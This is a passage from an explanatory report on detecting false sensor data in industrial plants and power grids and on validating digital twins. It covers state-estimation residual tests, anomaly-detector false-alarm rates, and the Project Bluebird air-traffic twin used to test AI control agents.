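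The balance also doesn't reveal a constant offset, because the changes in level are still correct if every reading is 0.20 m too low. Slow drift is hard to detect for a different reason. At 1 mm an hour, a sensor takes 200 hours to become 0.20 m wrong, and over that time the flow meters' errors would add up to about 4 m in the calculated level, which would hide the drift. Detecting either fault would require another measurement of the level itself.

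Nijsse and colleagues tested physics checks on real plant data. Their software learned rules from SWaT's normal records that link tank levels to flow meters, and each pump or valve to the flow it should produce. They designed the rules to screen data that several plants contribute to a shared detector, but also tested them on 35 recorded attacks. Five rules detected 12 of the attacks, and nine rules detected 20. The rules did not reject any of 25 batches of legitimate data from three water datasets. Physics checks like these seem to raise few false alarms, but they cover only the parts of a plant with enough meters. On a testbed with a boiler and steam turbine, the software found only three rules, all weak.

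### State estimation on a power grid

A power grid has many more overlapping measurements than the tank, and state estimation uses them all at once. Engineers write the measurements as

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of *m* meter readings, x is the list of *n* unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, and e is the list of measurement errors. The matrix H gives the reading each meter should show for a given state. Full grid models replace Hx with a nonlinear function, but the idea is the same.

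Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines carry it out, with no losses. The unknowns are the two outgoing flows, *x*₁ and *x*₂. A meter on each outgoing line should read *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a meter on the incoming line should read *x*₁ + *x*₂. Each meter has a standard error of 1 MW. The outgoing meters read 60 and 40 MW, which add up to 100 MW, but the incoming meter reads 106 MW, so the three readings cannot all be right.

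The usual method, weighted least squares, picks the state that minimizes

J = Σ (reading − expected reading)² / (standard error)²

Dividing by the squared standard error gives accurate meters more weight. Here the best fit is 62 and 42 MW going out and 104 MW coming in. Each reading is 2 MW from its estimate, so J = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.

If the meters have only their normal random errors, J follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, where *m* − *n* is the number of spare measurements. The substation has one spare measurement, so J would exceed 6.63 by chance 1% of the time. A value of 12 therefore triggers an alarm. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) describes this test with a false-alarm rate that the operator chooses.

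To find the faulty meter, the operator divides each residual by its standard deviation and suspects the meter with the largest result. A common threshold is three standard deviations, as in *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026). In the substation, all three meters tie at 3.5. As with two level sensors, one spare measurement can reveal an error but not locate it. If a second meter on the incoming line reads 100 MW, the meter reading 106 MW has the largest result, at 4.6.

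The operator can then remove the suspect meter and run the estimate again. This works well for isolated faults. But *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) explains that when several meters are wrong in related ways, a good meter can have the largest residual.

The test also depends on a correct H, which changes whenever a line goes out of service. If the model still includes a line that has tripped, as MISO's did in 2003, accurate readings appear wrong.

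### Errors that agree with the model

If the true flows are 60, 40 and 100 MW but the meters read 70, 40 and 110 MW, two readings are each 10 MW too high. The readings still balance, because 70 + 40 = 110, so J is zero and the estimator reports an outgoing flow of 70 MW instead of the true 60 MW.

The test looks only at disagreement among the readings, so it cannot detect errors that agree with the model. In symbols, if the errors added to the readings equal Hc for some list of numbers c, the estimate shifts by exactly c. Each expected reading moves as much as the actual one, and the residuals stay the same:

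(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

where x̂ is the original estimate. Liu and colleagues proved in 2009 that deliberate falsification could exploit this, and that the methods then in use for finding bad measurements shared the weakness. They also noted that an attacker would need to know the grid's configuration and be able to alter meter readings, neither of which is easy. The constant offset in the tank's level sensor is a simple case of the same problem.

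Liu and colleagues used a simplified linear model of the grid, but Xiao and Weng (2026) showed in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that the blind spot remains in the full alternating-current model. They illustrated this on simulated networks of 14 to 200 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. The limit applies to any detector that measures how far readings lie from the set of physically possible ones, including a neural network that learned this set from data. Defenders therefore cannot remove the blind spot by lowering the threshold or training a better detector of the same type, and need evidence that does not depend on the falsified readings.

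Attackers have already used consistent false data against industrial equipment. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, replayed recordings of normal readings to the plant's monitoring systems while it ran the centrifuges outside their normal operating range. The recordings were physically plausible because they came from the real plant.

### Protected measurements and authenticated devices

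If any two of the substation's three meters are protected so that operators can fully trust them, those two determine both outgoing flows, and a false reading from the third will conflict with those flows. More generally, operators can detect any false reading if the trusted measurements are enough to determine the whole state by themselves.

To tell whether sensor readings are right, operators need at least as many trusted measurements as their model of the system has unknowns. A grid model with *N* buses has 2*N* − 1 unknowns, namely the voltage magnitude at every bus and the voltage angle at all but one. A 14-bus test network needs at least 27 trusted measurements, and a 2,383-bus network needs at least 4,765. A utility that cannot afford to secure that many can still protect the measurements behind its most dangerous decisions, but the rest of its estimate of the grid's state remains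 exposed to false readings.

A small plant has cheaper options. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. A daily look into the tank gives a reading that no intruder on the network can change. It would catch slow drift, but not a fault that overflows the tank in 14 minutes. An independent sensor also needs its own path to the operator. If both level sensors report through the same PLC, anyone who controls that PLC can falsify both readings.

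Authentication protects readings in transit. The device uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and the receiver checks the code. Someone without the key cannot change the reading unnoticed. If each message also includes a counter or time stamp, the receiver can reject old messages that someone has recorded and resent unchanged over the network.

Authentication, like encryption, cannot correct a faulty sensor's reading, and malware inside the PLC can have false values authenticated. Authentication is also hard to add to old equipment. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many plants still use, has no authentication in its basic form, and some older devices lack the computing power for it.

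### Adding a known signal to the commands

Replayed sensor data show how the plant responded to earlier commands. Operators can check for replayed data by adding small random changes to current commands and seeing whether the sensor readings respond, a method called physical watermarking. The Bonneville Power Administration uses similar test signals on the western grid, but to measure how the grid oscillates.

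In the tank, the controller could raise or lower its chosen pump flow by 0.01 m³/s in a secret random pattern that changes every 15 minutes. Each change moves the level by 1.8 cm compared with the original plan. That is less than the 2.8 cm error in the difference between two level readings, so one interval is weak evidence. After *k* intervals, the expected match between the pattern and the level is about 0.64 × √*k* standard deviations, which reaches 3 standard deviations after about 22 intervals, or five and a half hours. A recording from another day should show no match over the same period.

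A change of 0.03 m³/s would give operators an answer in about 45 minutes, but it would disturb the plant three times as much. Operators would have to accept this disturbance every day to catch an event that may never occur, and some equipment cannot tolerate the disturbance. A watermark would also expose a stuck sensor, whose reading would not follow the pattern, but it would miss a constant offset, because a reading that is 0.20 m too low still rises and falls with the water level. An intruder who can see the actual commands may be able to fake the right response, so the pattern must be hidden from anyone who can falsify the readings.

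### Learned anomaly detectors

A learned detector is a model trained on records of normal operation that raises an alarm when new data look different. It can pick up relationships that no engineer wrote down. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, built one called GeCo whose alarms engineers can trace to a particular sensor. For each sensor and actuator, GeCo tries many simple equations and keeps the one that best predicts the next value. For one of SWaT's tanks, it found

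new level = old level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

which is the familiar tank equation with the floor area and units folded into the numbers. GeCo then adds up prediction errors over time, after subtracting an allowance for normal error. A small mismatch that persists can therefore trigger an alarm even if no single error is large.

Wolsing and colleagues compared GeCo with other detectors on four public datasets. SWaT contains 36 attacks, WADI (a water distribution testbed) has 14, HAI (a combined boiler, steam turbine and water treatment system) has 50, and BATADAL (a simulation of a city's water network) has 14. Each cell shows the share of attacks caught and the number of false alarms.

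| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo (learned equations) | 86%, 4 false | 79%, 0 false | 90%, 8 false | 100%, 0 false |
| SIMPLE (four basic checks) | 75%, 18 false | 64%, 8 false | 88%, 4 false | 71%, 4 false |
| Invariant (learned logical rules) | 86%, 182 false | 43%, 2 false | 50%, 12 false | 100%, 865 false |
| Seq2SeqNN (neural network) | 75%, 36 false | 64%, 7 false | 26%, 14 false | 14%, 1 false |

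GeCo did best overall, and on SWaT it also beat rules written by experts, which caught 53% of the attacks with 3 false alarms. The basic checks did nearly as well as GeCo on HAI, with half as many false alarms, and on every dataset they caught at least as many attacks as the neural network. A plant should probably try simple checks before buying anything complicated. GeCo's results may also somewhat overstate its performance, because its designers tuned its alarm settings separately for each dataset and did not count false alarms within a minute of an attack.

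A larger problem is that detectors can raise false alarms when normal operation changes. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors, including GeCo, with thresholds set to flag 1% of the normal readings in the training data. On later normal readings from SWaT, four detectors flagged 78% to 80%, while GeCo flagged 1.3%. The test does not show what had changed in the plant. Operators would soon switch off an alarm that sounds most of the time. Installing an AI controller could also cause false alarms, because it may run the pumps in patterns that are absent from the detector's training data.

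Retraining a detector on recent data can teach it to accept an attack, because the recent data may contain one. One attack in SWaT lasts about ten hours, and some detectors that kept updating came to treat it as normal. Shi and colleagues measured how often a detector gives a random attack reading a higher score than a random normal one. Across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, the average was 75.1% with no updating and 75.9% with updating in every case. It rose to 80.9% when they updated only where readings had stayed far from the training data, but they chose where to update using the whole recording, which a live plant would not have.

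Large language models have so far done poorly at this job. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes a test at RWTH Aachen University in which a detector based on one ran out of memory on a 96 GB machine when it monitored all of SWaT. When it monitored one part of the plant at a time, it gave near-constant alerts for most parts. More memory might fix the first problem, but operators would still need explanations of the alerts that they could check.

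Some power grid researchers give detectors more information than a single set of readings. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) adds constraints from the loops in the grid's layout, which separated falsified from normal readings better than detectors based on data alone. *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025) presents a method for keeping the estimate of the grid's state usable during an attack. On simulated networks of 30 to more than 3,000 buses, the method cut the estimation error from coordinated false data by over 70%. Each update took less than a minute on a laptop for a 2,383-bus network. This improvement is useful, but a controller would still receive a partly wrong estimate, and the researchers chose and simulated the attacks themselves.

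### What the testbeds leave out

Much of the evidence about learned detectors comes from a few datasets, which contain different mixtures of faults. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks in three of them by how the signals behaved. WADI's attacks mostly involve repeating patterns, HAI's involve sustained drift and oscillation, and SWaT's often involve frozen readings. Good results on SWaT may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can catch drift.

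The researchers also trained a standard classifier on SWaT. On a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, it scored 85% at separating attacks from normal operation but only 38% at naming the type of behavior. The drop suggests that operators would often learn that something is wrong without learning what. It does not mean that the detector missed more attacks, because the second task is harder and the researchers' own software assigned the labels. The type of problem matters because a sudden valve closure may call for an immediate shutdown, while a drifting sensor may need only recalibration.

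Some attacks may be too small for any detector to find reliably. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that three of WADI's 15 attack segments change the readings by less than one standard deviation of normal noise. Partly for this reason, its detector scored only 0.62 out of 1 on WADI, compared with 0.83 on SWaT. A change that small may also do little damage, unless it lasts long enough for the damage to add up.

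*On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026) compared ways of sorting continuous readings into categories for a detector and found that the best one depended on the performance measure. A vendor can therefore quote an accurate score that is a poor guide to the number of false alarms in a control room.

### How many alarms would be false?

CISA advises operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate, which is how often real problems occur. When real problems are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is low.

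In one of Shi and colleagues' tests on HAI, a detector caught 72.1% of the readings taken during attacks and wrongly flagged 2.19% of the normal ones. Suppose that a plant has the same detector and is under attack for one reading in 10,000, or about 53 minutes a year. Out of a million readings:

- 100 come from attacks, and the detector flags 72 of them.
- 999,900 are normal, and the detector flags about 21,900 of them.

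In a plant where attacks are rare, about 99.7% of the detector's flags would be false. In HAI's test data, where attacks make up 2.3% of the readings, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make only 56% of the flags false. Test data with frequent attacks can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be in a plant that is seldom attacked. A second scoring method wrongly flagged 0.51% of normal readings, but it caught only 38.4% of attack readings, and 99.3% of its flags would still be false in the plant where attacks are rare.

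Consecutive flags usually merge into one alarm, so operators would see fewer than 21,900 alarms. GeCo raised 4 false alarms on SWaT in four days of recordings, or about one a day. At that rate, a plant that suffers one attack a year would get about 365 false alarms for each real one. A control room could investigate one alarm a day, but after months of false ones, staff might not look closely at a real one. CISA warns that false alarms also distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

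Requiring a second check to agree would reduce false alarms. Suppose a physics check flags 70% of attack readings and 1% of normal ones, independently of the detector. Both checks together would flag about 50 attack readings and 219 normal ones, so 81% of the joint flags would be false instead of 99.7%. However, they would miss half of the attack readings instead of 28%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the two checks are unlikely to be fully independent. Starting a pump, for example, can briefly upset the balance between flow and level and also trigger a learned detector.

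## How is a digital twin shown to match the real system?

A physics check on a sensor works only if its equations describe the plant accurately. The tank's operators compare level readings with an equation that assumes a floor area of 500 m². If the true area is 450 m², the water rises 11% faster than the equation predicts, and a working sensor can look faulty during a long fill. The AI controller's pump settings depend on the same equation, so the error affects them too. Engineers therefore need evidence that the digital twin matches the real tank.

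### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

The National Academies committee divides the work into three tasks. Verification means checking that a program correctly solves the model's equations. Validation means finding out how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Uncertainty quantification means working out how far off a prediction could be and how much each source of error contributes.

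The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships, divides verification into several parts in its freely available *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024). The table applies these parts to the tank.

| Task | Question about the tank's twin | Example of an error it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Code verification | Does the program calculate the equation as written? | A programmer entered the time step as 15 (minutes) instead of 900 (seconds) |
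| Solution verification | Are the numerical approximations close enough? | The program holds the town's demand constant for 15 minutes while the real demand doubles |
| Stored representation verification | Do the stored dimensions match the physical tank? | Someone typed a floor area of 500 m² instead of 450 m² |
| Validation | Do predicted levels match measured levels in the conditions that matter? | The equation leaves out a leak |
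| Uncertainty quantification | How wide is the range of likely levels? | The operators trust a two-hour forecast as much as a 15-minute one |

A program can pass every verification test and still give results that don't match the real system. In 1996, the standard model of the western North American grid may have solved its equations correctly, but those equations left out some of the behavior that broke the grid apart.

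A validation result also means little without a stated use. Suppose the tank's twin usually predicts the level an hour ahead to within 10 cm. Operators could use that twin to plan tomorrow's electricity purchases, but they could not safely use it to fill the tank to 5 cm below the rim.

Validation depends as much on the range of conditions tested as on the model's intended use. The American Bureau of Shipping distinguishes the validation domain, the conditions the tests covered, from the application domain, the conditions in which people will use the model. It warns that predictions become less certain wherever the application domain extends beyond the validation domain.

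### A tank that is smaller than its twin

The wrong floor area has a much smaller effect over an hour when inflow barely exceeds outflow than over two hours when the pump runs at its full 0.30 m³/s and the town draws half that.

| | An ordinary hour | Two hours of hard filling |
|---|---|---|
| Net inflow | 0.02 m³/s | 0.15 m³/s |
| Rise predicted by the twin (500 m²) | 0.144 m | 2.16 m |
| Real rise (450 m²) | 0.160 m | 2.40 m |
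| Error from the wrong area | 0.016 m | 0.24 m |
| Standard deviation of instrument errors | 0.035 m | 0.050 m |

In the ordinary hour, the error is less than half a standard deviation of the noise from the level sensor and flow meters, which is too small to notice. In the hard fill, it is almost five standard deviations. If that fill starts at 3.70 m, the twin predicts a final level of 5.86 m, but the real water would reach 6.10 m and spill over the 6.0 m rim.

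More ordinary data would be of limited help. The tank drains about as often as it fills, so the twin's predictions are too low in some hours and too high in others, and the average error is close to zero. If an engineer plotted the measured changes in level against the predicted ones, the points would, with enough data, follow a line with a slope of 1.11 instead of 1. But two flow meters that both read 10% low would produce the same slope, so the plot would not show which number to correct.

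Frequently resetting the twin to the sensor's reading hides a wrong area value, just as it hides a stuck sensor. Over 15 minutes of the hard fill, the wrong area causes an error of only 3 cm, about the same as the noise. To validate a two-hour forecast, the operators have to let the twin run for two hours without correction.

They could do this safely by starting a test fill at 2.0 m. The twin would predict 4.16 m and the sensor would read about 4.40 m, well below the rim. Measuring the tank with a tape would be even easier and would show that the floor area was the cause.

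### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure of a twin's accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of its misses:

MAE = (1/*n*) × Σ |predicted value − measured value|

Here *n* is the number of comparisons. In ordinary hours, a twin with the correct floor area would have an MAE of about 2.8 cm from instrument errors alone. With the wrong area, the MAE rises only to about 3.1 cm.

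Some twins predict a range instead of a single value. The measure for these is coverage, the share of measured values that fall inside the predicted range:

coverage = measured values inside their range / *n*

A 95% range should contain the measured value about 95% of the time. If this share, called coverage, is lower, the twin's stated uncertainty is too small. If it is higher, the range can be too wide to be useful, since a range from empty to full would always contain the tank's level. For the tank, the instruments' errors give a 95% range of about ±7 cm over an ordinary hour and ±10 cm over the hard fill. When the twin uses the wrong area, coverage is still 93% in ordinary hours but falls below 1% in hard fills.

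Other measures compare whole distributions. These suit a twin that simulates many possible outcomes, such as the different times that a fill might take. Let F(*x*) be the share of outcomes that are no greater than *x*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the twin's share and the real one:

KS = max |F_twin(*x*) − F_real(*x*)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance adds up the gap over all values of *x*:

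W = ∫ |F_twin(*x*) − F_real(*x*)| d*x*

This is the average distance the twin's outcomes would have to move to match the real ones, so it has the same units as the outcomes. If the twin and the real system have the same number of outcomes, one can sort both lists and average the gaps between entries in the same position. Suppose four real fills took 50, 55, 60 and 65 minutes.

| Fill times simulated by the twin (minutes) | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
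|---|---|---|
| 51, 56, 61, 66 | 0.25 | 1 minute |
| 50, 55, 60, 85 | 0.25 | 5 minutes |
| 50, 55, 60, 125 | 0.25 | 15 minutes |

The KS distance is the same for all three twins, although the last one is off by an hour on one of its four fills. The Wasserstein distance shows the difference. Neither distance shows whether the twin's predictions are right for each day. If fills took 50 minutes on Monday and 65 on Tuesday, but the twin predicted 65 and then 50, both distances would be zero and the MAE would be 15 minutes.

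### The twin of UK en route airspace

Project Bluebird has published a detailed validation of a twin for air traffic control. The project is a partnership between NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, from 19,500 feet (5,900 m) upward. The twin's main purpose is to train and test AI agents that give instructions to aircraft.

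The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, with radar positions about every six seconds. Users choose one or more sectors of airspace in which an agent controls simulated aircraft, and the twin replays recorded traffic everywhere else. It can run up to 200 times faster than real time in simple scenarios, so reinforcement-learning agents can get the thousands of hours of practice they need. Its results do not yet affect real traffic, so by the National Academies' definition it is arguably closer to a very realistic simulator than to a full digital twin.

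The hardest part to get right is how aircraft climb and descend. Air traffic specialists commonly use the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a performance model from the European agency Eurocontrol. BADA works from an energy balance that is roughly

rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed / weight

with a further factor for energy that goes into changing speed. If drag exceeds thrust, the result is negative and the aircraft descends. For a given type of aircraft and starting altitude, BADA predicts a single path. Real paths vary, because controllers do not know an aircraft's exact mass, its airline's procedures or how quickly the pilot will respond.

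Bluebird's predictor keeps the energy balance but learns drag and airspeed from flight records. For a descending aircraft at altitude *h*, it uses

drag(*h*) = average drag(*h*) + α₁φ₁(*h*) + α₂φ₂(*h*) + …

Each φ is a typical pattern of variation in the records, and each α is a random number that sets how strongly the pattern appears. A similar equation gives the airspeed. The twin draws new random numbers for each aircraft to produce a realistic spread of descents, and the energy balance keeps them physically plausible. Setting every α to zero gives a single most likely path, which can be compared directly with BADA's.

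### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated goal. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets one out for the airspace twin. The table shows one branch of the argument, from the goal down to a single type of aircraft.

| Element | Example from the airspace twin |
|---|---|
| Goal | The twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses |
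| Context | The uses are training and testing AI agents, in London's en route airspace and in a training college's exercises |
| Strategy | Argue separately about the trajectory predictor |
| Claim | The predictor reproduces the variety of real descents by Boeing 737-800s |
| Evidence | KS and Wasserstein distances between simulated and recorded descents |
| Assumption | These two distances are suitable measures |
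| Justification | The KS distance shows the largest gap, and the Wasserstein distance is more sensitive to extreme values |

The whole case has four strategies, which cover the data, the virtual airspace, the trajectory predictor and the connection to AI agents. For the first three, engineers compare the data with the real world, a replay of past traffic with the data, and the predictor with the replay. This helps them trace an error to its source. For example, NATS's records sometimes label an instruction to "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. The team corrects the label by checking the radar record for when the real aircraft began to descend. Without that check, engineers might have adjusted a correct predictor to fix an error in the data.

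A weakness of this layout, which Keane and colleagues acknowledge, is that each strategy depends on the one before it. If the radar data are wrong, a predictor that matches them perfectly is wrong too.

Writing down assumptions lets outsiders dispute them. A regulator might accept the distances for descending 737s but object that a sample of recorded flights contains too few storms. However, a well-organized case can rest on weak evidence, so its numbers need as much attention as its structure.

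### Results for descending 737s

The Boeing 737-800 is the most common aircraft in this airspace, and descent is the hardest phase of flight to model. The team compared simulated descents with recorded descents that were not in the training data. The transition point in the table is the altitude where pilots switch between two ways of measuring airspeed.

| Quantity | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
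|---|---|---|
| Time to the bottom of descent | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |
| Airspeed above the transition point | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Airspeed below the transition point | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
| Descent rate above the transition point | 0.145 | 180 feet per minute |
| Descent rate below the transition point | 0.149 | 187 feet per minute |

A KS distance of 0.158 means that the share of simulated aircraft that had finished descending differed from the real share by up to 15.8 percentage points over the course of the descent. A Wasserstein distance of 31.8 seconds means that the simulated descent times would have to shift by that much on average to match the real distribution.

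It is hard to judge whether that is good enough, because the team set no pass mark. BADA could not serve as a benchmark because it gives one path instead of a distribution. Keane and colleagues instead checked whether the distributions looked similar and whether new versions of their model improved on old ones. That is a reasonable way to develop a model, but it could not settle a disagreement with a regulator about whether the model is accurate enough.

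BADA provides a benchmark for the most likely path. The team started both models from real traffic in the week of July 1, 2019, and compared their predictions for descending 737-800s with what the aircraft did.

| Mean absolute error | Airspace twin | BADA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 16.77 knots | 22.95 knots | 27% |
| Descent rate | 566 feet per minute | 1,009 feet per minute | 44% |

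The improvement is substantial, but the remaining error is large by the standards of air traffic control. Aircraft in this airspace must stay at least 5 nautical miles (9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (300 m) vertically. An error of 566 feet per minute would add up to 1,000 feet in less than two minutes if it stayed in the same direction. New radar readings would correct the predicted position long before then, but an agent that plans a descent ten minutes ahead has to plan without them.

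The test is also easier than it might have been because the test week falls in July to September 2019, the same period the predictor's training data come from. Results from a winter week or a more recent year would better show how the twin handles unfamiliar conditions.

### Thirty-one training exercises

The twin also has to reproduce the exercises that NATS uses to train new controllers. These take place in a fictional sector called Medway, and instructors designed each one around particular conflicts between aircraft. If a simulated aircraft climbs too slowly, a planned conflict may disappear, making the exercise too easy.

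Trainees had worked through the 31 practice exercises on the college's simulator, with 32 runs of each. The team fed the instructions from every run into the twin and, every six seconds, measured the distance between each aircraft's position in the twin and its position in the simulator. Instructors judged that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the minimum separations, would hardly affect the conflicts. The average errors for all 31 exercises were well below these thresholds.

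This result comes from comparing two simulations, so it does not show that the twin matches real aircraft. Keane and colleagues treat the comparison partly as verification, because the college simulator provides known answers that reveal mistakes in the twin's code.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) also counted the individual aircraft that exceeded the thresholds in the three exam exercises.

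| Exam exercise | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error | Aircraft beyond a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet | 0% |
| 2 | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet | 7.9% |

Exercise 3 had the smallest average horizontal error but by far the most aircraft beyond a threshold, which the averages alone would not reveal. The team checked those aircraft by hand and confirmed that none of them created or removed a conflict. Checking by hand is feasible for three exercises but would be impractical for thousands of hours of training.

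### How the AI agents did

Once the twin could reproduce the exam, the team used it to examine two agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with controllers and from training materials, so it is not a learned system. Falcon uses an optimization program to search for safe and efficient routes. Each agent controlled three 30-minute simulated exercises. Instructors watched and wrote reports, and a separate assessor gave the final grades, much as in the exam for human trainees.

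| Agent and date | Skills graded satisfactory | Skills graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | Safety, controlling, planning, coordination |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

In January, some aircraft under Hawk's control left the sector at the wrong altitude. Hawk's developers used the assessor's comments to change its rules, so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed altitude.

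Hawk's safety grade did not improve. The assessor noted that aircraft stayed far enough apart throughout, but recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Controllers learn to give instructions that remain safe even if no further instructions follow. For example, when one aircraft has to climb through the altitude of another that is crossing its path, a computer may predict that the climb will finish in time. A careful controller still stops the climb first at 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, in case the pilot responds late or the wind changes.

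A test that only counted aircraft that came too close would therefore have given Hawk a perfect score. Even that score would have been weak evidence over only 90 minutes. If such events happened at random an average of twice an hour, an agent would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 90 minutes without one.

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade, which is true of the number of skills it passed. But a trainee has to pass every skill, and safety is the most important. The exam is only an early step in a controller's training, and the version for agents leaves out radio communication and human factors.

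To measure the uncertainty in human grading, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The instructors' agreement in ranking was 0.64, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). This was well above chance, and agreement was about as high for agents as for people. Still, instructors disagreed often enough that one instructor's grade would be an unreliable basis for approving an agent.

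### Why averages are too weak for live control

Keane and colleagues describe their assurance case as a map of the evidence still needed and the thresholds it must meet. They do not claim to have assured the twin, even for use in training agents. They address accuracy and fidelity, and leave safety to a later case.

The twin also has known gaps. It simplifies the busy lower airspace around London's airports and does not support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait. Its predictor distinguishes types of aircraft but not individual ones, so it uses the same distribution for a heavily loaded 737 and a nearly empty one. Users have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand.

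Keane and colleagues say that safety assurance for live operation would need stricter thresholds, a search for the conditions in which the twin fails, and measures such as Value at Risk instead of averages. Value at Risk is the error that a model stays within for a chosen share of cases. If the tank's twin were tested on 980 ordinary hours and 20 hard fills, the MAE would be about 3.5 cm, which looks harmless. The 99% Value at Risk would be about 24 cm, from which operators could tell that something is wrong.

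Value at Risk reveals the larger error here only because the tests include hard fills. If the tests covered 1,000 ordinary hours instead, it would be about 10 cm. Engineers therefore also have to search for failures by comparing the twin with the real system under unusual combinations of conditions. For the tank, one obvious test is the longest fill at the highest pump speed.

### Can the twin and the agent be assured separately?

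Keane and colleagues assume for now that a twin can be assured once and then used to test many agents, but they leave the question open. They point out that a twin and an agent may together produce behavior that testing each one alone would not reveal. If an agent learned from scenarios that the twin generated, it is also unclear how to judge the agent without judging those scenarios.

The tank shows how such behavior could arise. Suppose its operators have always kept the level steady, and the twin matches their records well. They then install an AI controller that saves money by pumping hard when electricity is cheap. Hard fills, once rare, now happen every night. The twin and the tank haven't changed, but the twin is now used mostly in the conditions where it is least accurate.

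The conditions a validation must cover therefore depend partly on the agent. A practical compromise might be to validate the twin for a stated range of conditions, record which conditions each new agent creates, and repeat the validation if an agent goes outside the range. This would catch the tank's problem, but not an agent that finds a flaw within the approved range. Only trials on real equipment can show how well controllers perform when they move from a twin to a real plant.

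### How much evidence does a use need?

Some industry methods require more evidence when a wrong model could do more harm. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, describes one in *Assurance of simulation models* (2021). Users first assess the risk of the application and use it to set the level of confidence the model must meet. They then check whether the model's supplier is mature enough for that level. Finally, they examine the model itself, including reviewing its concept, verifying the program and validating the results against reality.

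DNV's *Accuracy and assurance in co-simulations* gives the grid for choosing the level, where a higher number calls for more confidence in the model.

| Uncertainty about whether the model represents reality | Minor harm | Significant harm | Severe harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 4 | Not trusted |

The bottom right cell is useful because it rules out some models no matter how much testing their owners offer to do. But the table depends on people recognizing their own uncertainty. Before August 1996, planners might well have put the western power grid model in the "low" row. DNV (2023) has a separate recommended practice for digital twins, which also covers the organization that maintains the twin and the risk of relying on its output.

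The American Bureau of Shipping bases its sample method on how much a model influences a decision:

influence score = 2 × authority + 2 − other information

Authority is scored 0 if the model only informs people, 1 if it recommends a decision and 2 if it decides automatically. Other information is scored from 0 for none to 2 for ample data and a second credible model. A second grid combines the model's influence with the possible harm. Suppose the tank's operators have some other information, which scores 1, and an overflow could immediately endanger people.

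| Use of the tank's twin | Influence score | Influence | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows operators a forecast | 1 | Low | Medium |
| Proposes a pump setting for approval | 3 | Medium | High |
| Sets the pump in closed-loop control | 5 | High | High |

Under this formula, closed-loop control always counts as high influence, even when plenty of other information is available. A utility that validated a twin for forecasts would therefore have to reassess it before letting it control the pump. The higher rating calls for stricter evidence. For a forecast, the operators might take the floor area from an old drawing, but for closed-loop control they should measure it.

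The evidence can also support approving the twin for limited use. The tank's owners might accept it for forecasts of up to an hour when the net flow is below 0.05 m³/s, because the twin's wrong value for the tank's area then causes an error of at most 4 cm. Neither method determines how much error is tolerable. For the tank, this follows from the distance to the rim, but for a power grid or a busy sector of airspace, experts have to work it out and justify it.

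### Gaps in validation practice

The National Academies committee found that existing validation methods are not yet adequate for digital twins. Engineers developed many of them for simulations that stay the same after testing. A twin changes whenever it is corrected with new data, and the physical system changes too, so validation has to continue during operation. The committee also found a lack of standards for reporting validation results, and too little attention to how confident users should be in a model's output. Without reporting standards, one vendor can quote an average error and another a worst-case error, and a buyer cannot compare them fairly.

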